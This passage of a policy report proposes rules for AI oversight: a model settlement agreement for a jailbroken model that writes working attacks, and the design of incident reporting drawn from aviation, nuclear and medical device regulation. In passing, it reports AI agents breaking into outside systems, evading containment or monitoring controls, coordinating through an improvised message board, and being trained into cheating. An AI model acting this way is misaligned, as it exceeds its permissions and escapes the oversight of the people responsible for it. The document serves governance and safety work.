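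### Release, replacement models and end dates

San Onofre's letter listed the actions required for restart, and only written permission from the NRC could end the restriction. But it set no deadline for the NRC to decide. Edison submitted its plan in October 2012 and still had no decision when it announced in June 2013 that it would close both reactors. By 2015 it was decommissioning the plant, according to the NRC's *Southern California Edison Company; San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station*.

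Eight months would be longer than many frontier models last. An AI agreement should give the authority a deadline of days or weeks to approve the release or identify the requirement that the developer hasn't met. If the authority misses the deadline, passing the decision to an independent expert named in the agreement is safer than letting the limit lapse automatically. An automatic lapse might allow the release of a dangerous model because the authority was short of staff.

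The fix can become outdated as soon as the developer releases its next model. The worn tubes at San Onofre were in replacement steam generators in their first period of operation, so even a like-for-like replacement can introduce a fault. A new AI model differs from its predecessor much more than a like-for-like replacement does. It may resist the old technique but be vulnerable to a variant, or a minor bypass may become serious because the new model is more capable at hacking.

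The agreement should cover later models that match or exceed the original model in the relevant ability, and require the developer to repeat the test for the flaw before releasing them. If it covered every later model, the developer would waste time testing small models that couldn't cause the harm. The parties should agree in advance on a capability test that decides which models qualify, because a developer about to launch a product will have an incentive to say that it doesn't.

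The parties must also choose between a long and a short term. Ten years, as in Illuminate's case, suits a duty to protect stored data, but a jailbreak test written in 2026 would probably be useless by 2036. A short term lets the developer stall until the agreement expires. The best solution is probably to require both a minimum period and a condition, such as 18 months and at least one successor model that has passed the test. Corporate Compliance Insights' *You Settled With FTC. Now Comes Consent Decree* advises companies to negotiate early exits tied to milestones. Authorities can accept early exits if the milestones are measurable, since this rewards companies for finishing sooner.

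### Penalties and publication

A penalty has to be large enough that a company would expect to lose money by breaching the agreement. If breaking a term saves a developer $10 million and has a one in four chance of being discovered, any penalty below $40 million leaves the developer better off on average. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty would hardly affect a large AI company. A daily charge works well for late reports, and a share of the model's revenue works well for serious breaches because that penalty grows with the benefit of keeping the model on sale.

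The authority can also revive its original claim, but only if the claim hasn't expired. The families in Boeing's case argued that it would be too late to charge the company again if it broke the 2025 agreement. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because the original charge was still pending when Boeing signed (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). An AI agreement should explicitly pause any time limits on the original claim.

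The agreement should also specify who can enforce it. Cruise's order gives outsiders no rights, and the crash victims' families couldn't undo Boeing's deal even though the judge found some of their objections persuasive. Giving the company that reported a jailbreak a right to sue would protect the agreement if officials changed their minds about enforcing it. But a cloud provider might use that right to harass a competitor, so the parties could limit it to missed tests and other breaches that are easy to prove.

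Boeing's progress reports stay confidential unless prosecutors decide otherwise. The NRC made Edison's letter public and asked the company for a redacted copy of anything sensitive. The NRC's approach is better for AI because publishing the terms and test totals lets customers and rival developers judge the fix. The parties can still keep the attack technique secret until everyone affected has had time to repair the flaw.

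### A model agreement

*This is an illustration for a hypothetical case, not legal advice. A cloud provider (the Host) has found a jailbreak that gets Model A to write working attacks on common business software. The Developer sells Model A through the Host and other platforms. A government body (the Authority) has restricted the model under a law that lets it do so.*

1. **Facts.** The Host's technique worked in 140 of 200 attempts. The Developer accepts this result but doesn't accept the Authority's view of its severity.
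2. **Scope.** These terms cover the technique and its variants on every platform that sells Model A. They also cover any older model that answers in its place, and any later model that scores at least as well on the Authority's hacking test.
3. **Interim limit.** The public may use Model A, but the Developer will block cybersecurity work except for users whose identity it has checked. The limit ends after 30 days unless the Authority renews it and publishes its reasons.
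4. **Fix.** The Tester will prepare five types of variant that the Developer hasn't seen. For each type, it will make 628 attempts with separately written prompts. The fix passes if no more than two attempts of each type produce a working attack, and if the safeguards block no more than 12 of 1,000 harmless programming requests.
5. **Retests.** After a failure, the Developer must change the safeguards before trying again. The Tester will use new prompts and publish the number of tests.
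6. **Tester.** The Developer will propose three candidates with no financial interest in it or its rivals. The Authority will choose one and pay the fee from money the Developer deposits. The Tester may not work for the Developer for two years after the agreement ends.
7. **Reports.** The Developer will report every month on new variants and changes to the safeguards. It will tell the Authority and the Host within 24 hours of confirming a new bypass. A senior executive will sign each report.
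8. **Records.** The Developer will keep the model version, logs and test results until one year after the agreement ends. It will provide them within five working days of a request, and list anything it withholds and why.
9. **Release.** Within ten working days of a pass, the Authority will lift the limit or state in writing which term the Developer hasn't met. If it does neither, an independent expert named in this agreement will decide within five days.
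10. **New models.** The Developer will repeat the test before releasing any later model that these terms cover. A model that fails may go on sale only with the limit in term 3.
11. **Breach.** A late report costs $100,000 a day. If the Developer conceals a bypass or skips a test, it will pay all its revenue from the model since the breach began, and the limit in term 3 will return. It will have five days to respond before paying. The Authority or the Host may enforce this term in court.
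12. **Publication.** The Authority will publish this agreement and all test totals. Nobody will publish the technique until other affected developers have had 90 days to fix it.
13. **End.** The agreement ends after 18 months if at least one later model has passed the test, and otherwise when one does. The Authority may act on an earlier breach for six months after that.

A filter that blocks 99.9 per cent of each type of variant would pass all five parts of the attack test about 88 per cent of the time if the attempts were independent. Writing the prompts separately makes the attempts more independent, but prompts of the same type are still similar, so the real confidence is somewhat lower than calculated. The dollar amounts are guesses that the parties would need to adjust to the Developer's revenue.

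If no authority has this power, the Host and Developer could sign a similar contract between themselves. The Host could enforce the interim limit on its own platform but could not control sales elsewhere.

### When the authority can't judge the fix

Even precise terms can be enforced only if someone can tell whether the company has met them. The NRC has its own engineers, who could question Edison's explanation of the worn tubes. NHTSA had less basis for judging Cruise. Its order required Cruise to report progress against safety benchmarks, but let the company decide which benchmarks it had to meet before expanding. NHTSA and Cruise would then agree on the measures to report. This was understandable for a new technology, but setting its own benchmarks gave Cruise an obvious advantage.

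AI regulators are in a similar position. In the US government, some of the relevant expertise is at CAISI, which can test a model but can't penalise its developer. Officials with stronger powers may accept a weak fix because the developer's presentation is convincing, or reject a good one because they can't follow the evidence. Naming a technical body or outside tester in the agreement helps prevent both mistakes, but it doesn't help much if the few people who understand the model all work for developers or hope to. This is another reason to pay independent testers well.

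Numerical targets also encourage companies to focus on the number at the expense of other safety work. A developer bound to block one kind of attack may move engineers away from a worse flaw that no agreement covers. Boeing's broad duty avoided this problem, but compliance with it was harder to measure. An AI agreement can combine a precise test for the known flaw with a wider duty to report new ones, so that the developer can't comply by passing the test while ignoring new flaws.

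### The case for flexible pledges

Binding settlements are slow to negotiate. NHTSA and Cruise took almost a year after the crash to agree on an order, and Boeing reached its agreement 22 months after the second 737 Max crash. Anthropic, by contrast, had a new classifier and the government's consent to restore its models within three weeks of withdrawing them. Negotiating penalties might have added months, during which users would have had either no model or an unrepaired one.

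A company may also offer more when it isn't risking a fine. Anthropic promised research staff and computing power that the US government had no legal power to demand. If breaking any promise carried a penalty, companies would promise only what they were sure to deliver. When nobody yet knows how to measure a failure, as with agents that take unauthorised shortcuts in ordinary tasks, a fixed target could also commit everyone to the wrong test for years.

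These are good reasons to leave research, information sharing and experimental safeguards flexible. They are much weaker for a jailbreak that testers can reproduce, because the parties can measure how well the fix works, and a developer that is confident in its fix risks little by accepting a test.

A letter like the NRC's could combine some of the speed of a pledge with some of the force of an order. The NRC sent it eight weeks after the leak, confirming commitments that Edison had written itself. But the reactors couldn't restart without permission, and the NRC could turn the commitments into an order. An authority that can restrict a model could use such a letter for the first few weeks, then replace it with a full agreement if the repair takes longer or later models need testing.

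Acting quickly can leave the public out, however. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the NRC was in effect changing San Onofre's licence without the legally required hearing. A board of administrative judges partly agreed in May 2013, according to the NRC's *ASLB* (2013), but the next month Edison gave up on restarting the plant. If an informal letter restricting an AI model stays in force for months, outsiders should also be able to challenge it, both customers who have lost access to the model and people who think officials are bringing it back too soon.

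## Designing a reporting system with lessons from other industries

Officials designing a reporting system for frontier AI can borrow from industries that have had one for decades. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Nuclear plants report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and medical device makers report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The newest of the four systems was created by CIRCIA, a cyber incident law whose reporting duties haven't begun.

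| | Aviation (ASRS) | Nuclear power | Medical devices | Cyber incidents (CIRCIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics or anyone else, voluntarily | Plant operators, by law | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals, by law | Operators of critical infrastructure, by law once the rule takes effect |
| What they report | Any safety problem short of an accident or crime | Emergencies, safety shutdowns, failures of safety systems | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred | Substantial incidents and ransom payments |
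| Deadline | None, but 10 days to qualify for immunity | 1, 4 or 8 hours by phone; 60 days in writing | Manufacturers: 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals: 10 working days | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments |
| Volume | About 126,000 reports a year | Hundreds of phone notices a year | More than a million reports a year | None yet |

### Evidence that reporting improves safety

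In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. Their company told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 to fill that gap. NASA credits it with helping to shape the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments, but calls the number of accidents it has prevented "unknowable".

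Nuclear power has a similar history. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misinterpreted the signs. Eighteen months later much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, where the staff had received no clear warning about the Ohio event, and the reactor partly melted. The NRC then introduced its rule on immediate notices. Serious events at American reactors have since become much rarer, but the industry also improved its training and began inspecting its own plants, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from reporting.

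Medical device reporting has a mixed record, partly because many problems are never reported. In 1986 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals and was even less likely to hear about serious ones. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report. Manufacturers still file many reports late. In a 2025 BMJ study, Everhart and colleagues found that about 71 per cent arrived within the 30-day limit and about 9 per cent took more than six months. Reports sometimes lead to action, though it can take years. In 2019 the FDA moved to tighten its control of surgical staplers after counting more than 41,000 reports dating back to 2011, 366 of them about deaths.

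CIRCIA offers no evidence yet because its reporting rule hasn't taken effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version, and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino reports that only federal civilian agencies currently have to notify CISA of incidents. The final rule's text isn't public, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley.

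The best statistics on mandatory reporting come from older state laws on data breaches. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's comparison of nine industries, cites a study of laws that make companies report breaches to the state's attorney general. The study found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because companies took more care once they had to report.

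These results suggest that voluntary reports to a neutral body spread lessons well, while compulsory reports to an enforcer may also deter carelessness. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering their mistakes. An AI regime should therefore have both a compulsory and a voluntary channel.

### What companies should have to report

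A reporting threshold based on serious harm would exclude most of the useful evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82 per cent caused none. California's threshold for AI, which is based on deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses, would have excluded nearly all of those incidents.

A lower threshold has to be precise, because companies take advantage of vague ones. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies did not disclose these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. When the rules were unclear about which safety documents car makers had to hand over, they denied that defects existed, and one later recalled cars for a problem it had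 denied.

The nuclear and device rules avoid some of this trouble by making certain near misses reportable, and by defining them through the failure of equipment. A plant operator must report a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system that day. A device maker must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. For AI, the equivalent triggers could be:

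- An agent enters or changes an outside system without permission.
- An agent gets past a control that was supposed to contain or monitor it.
- Somebody copies a model's weights without authorisation.
- A tester confirms a universal jailbreak in a model that is on sale.

Engineers can usually check these against logs or test results within days, without guessing how many people might have died. The Hugging Face break-in, the Medicare breach and the visa applications would all have qualified. Monthly totals could cover failed attempts, as well as escapes in tests built to provoke them if the agent stayed inside the developer's own systems.

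The duty to report should cover training and internal testing, where most of the publicly known incidents of 2026 happened. Medicine already has a similar rule for trials of experimental devices, under which a researcher who discovers an unexpected serious harm must report it to the trial's sponsor and ethics board within 10 working days. The case for reporting is stronger for AI in one respect, because the owners of the websites that agents broke into had not consented to the risk as trial patients do.

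### How fast

The NRC's rules are a good model because the time allowed depends on what officials could still do about the event.

| Event | Nuclear plants | A possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency in progress | Phone the NRC within 1 hour, straight after warning state and local authorities | Warn the affected organisation first, then phone officials within 1 hour |
| Shutdown for safety reasons | Phone within 4 hours | Notify within 24 hours of withdrawing a model or stopping a test |
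| Failed safeguard, no immediate danger | Phone within 8 hours | Notify within 72 hours |
| Cause and repair | Written report within 60 days | The same, with updates if the cause is still unclear |

The written nuclear report covers the cause (if known), the safety consequences, the planned corrections and any similar events at the same plant. These details can wait for the written report, so the first notice can be short and incomplete. An AI law should explicitly allow this, since OpenAI delayed its notice to Australia to give a fuller account.

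The main weakness of the AI deadlines is that they start only when a company discovers an incident. Two rules from other industries would help. Under the FDA's rules, a manufacturer normally counts as aware of a reportable event once any of its employees is. With the same rule, an AI company couldn't claim ignorance on the grounds that an alert never reached its lawyers. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) goes further, giving a pilot who wants immunity 10 days to report a violation from when he or she became aware of it "or should have been aware." The same wording in AI rules would let a regulator question a company that had left its logs unread for 40 days.

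Even an established regulator can require too many urgent notices. In 2018, the nuclear industry petitioned the NRC to stop requiring immediate notices for nonemergency events, arguing that the inspectors stationed at each plant already hear about them. The NRC agreed in 2021 to consider the issue (*Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events*), and its staff later planned a rule that would drop some of the notices. The industry's argument doesn't yet apply to AI companies, which have no resident government inspectors, but it would if Congress put evaluators inside them, as the SAFE AI Act proposes.

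### Who should receive the reports

The FAA asked NASA to collect pilots' reports because NASA can't punish pilots. A regulator may also prefer not to hear bad news. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport. Investigators later heard that FAA managers had often discouraged staff from filing reports because it "made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*.

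A neutral recipient doesn't guarantee reports, though. NASA runs a similar system for railways, and Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies had joined it.

In the United States, the CERT Coordination Center seems a better choice than CAISI to receive voluntary reports, since it already handles voluntary reports of software vulnerabilities and regulates nobody. Like NASA, CAISI has technical staff and can't fine anyone. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market, and officials have asked CAISI's staff to report informally to the White House. A developer would be unwise to assume that a candid account of a near miss would stay with CAISI's engineers. Compulsory reports should go to whichever agency can enforce the duty to report.

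Users and outside researchers also need a way to report problems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed that an independent body receive compulsory, voluntary and public reports. Many reports from the public will go to the wrong organisation first. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers who reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a government agency. For AI, the equivalent of the shop is often a cloud provider or the maker of an app built on somebody else's model, so the law should require those companies to pass serious reports to the developer and the regulator within a day.

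### Confidentiality and safe harbours

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes great care to hide who filed a report. NASA's analysts delete anything that could identify the people involved and return the name slip to the reporter without keeping a copy. The FAA has promised not to ask for identities and can't use the reports in enforcement, except in cases of crimes and accidents.

ASRS also gives reporters a limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their certificate as long as:

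1. the violation was inadvertent;
2. it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified;
3. the FAA hasn't found the person in violation during the previous five years;
4. the person sent NASA a report within 10 days.

A safe harbour for AI companies could copy most of this, but the five-year condition would soon exclude every large developer. Anthropic found four break-ins in its own logs within about two months. A better condition would exclude a company only if it had the same kind of failure before and didn't fix it.

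A safe harbour also has to address the fear, which Hoefer describes, that candid reports will become evidence in court. An American company has no constitutional right against self-incrimination, although its employees do. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would report more if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Fear of creating evidence also leads some firms to keep fewer records, which would make investigations harder.

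CIRCIA has a sensible compromise. Courts can't admit a company's report as evidence, but plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying logs and messages and use them to prove the same facts. The protection also gives companies a reason to report, because if they don't, CISA can subpoena the information, and regulators and prosecutors may use it. A similar AI law would protect companies that report candidly while leaving a hospital free to sue over an agent that had damaged its systems.

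*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, pairs safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Safe harbours need these penalties because a company with immunity for whatever it filed could send a vague paragraph about each incident and avoid punishment.

### When a company stays silent

An official can't enforce a duty to report an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Employees are often the only people who can reveal it, but doing so puts at risk their jobs, their shares and their prospects in a small industry. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

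California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the Attorney General or federal authorities if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. These rules leave out contractors and most engineers. They also have the same weakness as the reporting threshold, because an employee who reveals a concealed break-in that hurt nobody might not be reporting a violation or a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law covers more people, but only if they suspect a violation.

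Federal trade secret law has the same gap. It protects someone who confidentially gives a secret to officials to report a suspected violation of law. If no law makes the incident reportable, an engineer who hands over the logs may not be protected. Lowering the reporting threshold would therefore also protect whistleblowers, without amending the whistleblower laws.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as current employees. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel. American nuclear and aviation workers have had federal protection for decades. After retaliation, nuclear workers have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and aviation workers have 90. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend similar protection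 to AI workers who report a serious danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law.

Whistleblowers are a poor substitute for routine reports. They usually come forward late, may know only some of the facts, and can expose an attack method if they go to the press. A secure government channel reduces the risk of exposure if the officials who run it can understand the evidence and act on it quickly.

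### Getting the lessons to other developers

Collecting reports achieves little if nobody looks for patterns in them. Before the 2025 collision near Reagan airport, which killed 67 people, a voluntary reporting system had recorded 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft from October 2021 to December 2024, according to FlightGlobal. That is about 13 a day. The FAA mostly reviewed the reports one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the agency did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time.

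AI officials could easily repeat this mistake. If a regulator checked only whether each break-in met the legal definition, it might miss that agents from several companies had begun using the same kind of improvised message board. The body that receives reports needs analysts whose job is to compare incidents across companies, and a duty to publish what they find.

ASRS sends warnings to organisations that can fix a hazard. It has issued more than 8,150 of them from 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280 reports. An AI equivalent should also require a reply within a fixed time, because the FAA had plenty of information about the helicopters but no one forced it to respond.

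At present, AI developers notify each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers threats to the models themselves, so an agent that breaks into a website on its own isn't clearly covered. Developers outside the Forum receive nothing through it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that the law needs better requirements for sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them are different tasks, and that a single mechanism for all three would do each badly. This is a fair point about design, since a warning to competitors, for instance, has to be quick and needn't identify who was at fault.

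### GovAI's recommendations and the OECD's form

In September 2026 GovAI made seven recommendations for improving the AI reporting laws. Experience elsewhere supports most of them.

| GovAI's recommendation | Closest precedent | How well the precedent supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Device malfunctions; faults in nuclear safety systems | Well, if the law defines near misses by a failed safeguard |
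| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Trials of experimental devices | Well |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Air accident investigations | Well, but AI has no such investigator yet |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Aircraft registrations; identification codes on medical devices | Partly, since an agent can hide its identity and a pacemaker can't |
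| Specify what data developers must keep | Flight recorders; device makers' incident files, kept for at least two years | Well |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | ASRS immunity | Partly, since ASRS protects individuals and the railway version attracted few companies |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Corrective actions in nuclear reports | Well, and the helicopter data show what happens without it |

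The recommendation on safe harbours is the least certain, so GovAI is right to call for a pilot. Officials could run one for two years and compare the number of incidents each developer reports with the number found by auditors, victims and outside researchers. If outsiders still find most of the incidents, the safe harbour isn't working.

*Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, is in effect a shared form. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, the system involved and its effects on people and the planet. It leaves countries free to decide how to respond and doesn't specify who must report, how fast or with what protection, so a government could adopt it and still receive no reports. It would be most useful for combining reports from several countries, because analysts can't count similar incidents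 that each country describes differently. For frontier models, the form would also need technical details such as the exact model version, the agent's permissions and the safeguard that failed.

### Objections to a broader duty

Lowering the threshold may overwhelm officials with trivial reports, though the risk is smaller for the frontier AI laws, which cover only a handful of organisations, than for CIRCIA, which would cover more than 300,000 by the estimate in *Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure Delayed to 2026*. Commenters warned that CIRCIA's broad definition would send CISA too many low-impact incidents, according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Sorting reports can also be cheap, as it is in aviation. NASA's *Supporting Statement* (2025) puts the cost of processing ASRS forms at about $3 million a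 year, or roughly $24 per report. Each AI report would cost much more to process, because an AI incident takes far longer to understand than a pilot's one-page account, but there would be far fewer of them.

Reporting minor events as monthly totals would reduce the volume further, but the totals should be public. The FDA once let device makers file summaries of well-known problems in a database that the public couldn't see. Kaiser Health News found in 2019 that they had reported at least 1.1 million incidents there since 2016. In 2016 alone, that database recorded nearly 10,000 surgical stapler malfunctions, while the public database showed 84 stapler injuries and malfunctions. After these findings, the FDA closed the programme and released the data.

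Leaks are a more serious worry, because a government database of unfixed jailbreaks would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. The best protection is to keep the dangerous details out of the database. Officials need to know that a safeguard has failed, which models are affected and when the developer expects to fix the flaw, but they rarely need the prompt that caused the failure. Government testers who do need the prompt can examine it on the developer's premises or in a classified system. CISA can already shield voluntary reports on critical infrastructure from public records requests, but this doesn't protect them from hackers.

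A reporting duty would be harder on small firms than on Google. Filling in a form is quick (NASA allows half an hour), but finding the cause of an agent's behaviour can take a team weeks. The law could require small developers to file the same early notice as everyone else, but give them more time or government help with the full report. Exempting them altogether would be a mistake, because an agent from a 30-person company can break into a hospital's computer systems as easily as one from a large company.

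The complaint about duplicate reports is well founded. In 2023, 22 American agencies had at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents between them. By January 2027 a single AI incident could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, each with its own deadline. CIRCIA lets a company skip its report to CISA if it has sent substantially similar information to another federal agency that has agreed to share it. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule to existing reporting requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The US Coast Guard's National Response Center goes further. It takes one call about an oil spill or railway accident and alerts the other agencies itself. An AI version could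 accept one form, based on the OECD's, and forward it to every government the company selects.

### Where the comparison breaks down

ASRS can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of others. Frontier AI has so few developers that if a report described 1,200 agents building a message board during a hacking test, every competitor would know whose it was, even with the name removed. AI developers therefore need legal limits on how officials use their reports more than they need anonymity. The small number of companies also helps officials, who can phone all of them in an afternoon and will notice if one never reports anything.

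Frontier models change much faster than reactors. A report due in 60 days may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. CIRCIA's rule has taken more than four years to write. A legislature should put the basic duty to report in the statute and let an agency revise the list of reportable events every year, after public comment.

Secrecy is harder to solve. Airlines compete on fares and routes, so they lose little by warning each other about a confusing approach to an airport. By contrast, the most useful lesson from an AI incident may be that a particular training method taught models to cheat, and that method may be one of the company's main trade secrets. Companies will probably share lessons about containment and monitoring fairly readily, but officials will likely have to compel them to share lessons about training. Wei and Heim add that unions helped run some of the FAA's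 other voluntary programmes but hardly exist in AI.

Investigators also have no agreed method for finding the causes of AI incidents, whereas an engineer can examine a stuck valve and show why it failed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and METR studied many of the same agents and reached different conclusions about what the agents were trying to do. If a law requires a single "root cause" within 60 days, companies will name one even if they haven't found it. The incident report should instead list the explanations investigators considered, the tests they ran, including reruns, and how confident they are in each explanation.

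### The choices and the reasons for them

| Choice | Case for the narrower option | Case for the broader option | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Serious harm only: few reports, little dispute | Any failed safeguard: far more to learn from | Short list of events that engineers can check |
| Near misses | Voluntary: more candour, lower cost | Compulsory: companies can't hide the embarrassing ones | Compulsory for failed containment, totals for failed attempts, voluntary for the rest |
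| Internal testing | Exempt: protects research and secrets | Covered: most known incidents of 2026 happened there | Covered, except for provoked behaviour that stays inside the developer's systems |
| Speed | One later report: more accurate | Immediate notice: victims can still act | 1 to 72 hours depending on the danger, causes within 60 days |
| Recipient | Regulator only: one office, with power to act | Neutral body as well: people report more freely | Regulator for compulsory reports, neutral body for voluntary ones, one shared form |
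| Confidentiality | Publish little: protects attack methods and secrets | Publish more: customers and researchers can check the regulator | Public summaries and totals, with attack methods held separately |
| Safe harbour | None: full accountability | Broad immunity: more reports | No fines for prompt, honest reports of inadvertent failures; victims can still sue |
| Whistleblowers | Safety staff and legal violations only: fewer leaks | All workers and serious dangers: reveals what companies hide | All workers, contractors and testers, through a secure official channel |
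| Sharing lessons | Members of an industry group: more trust | Every developer: no one misses a warning | Anonymised alerts to all developers, with a deadline for replies |
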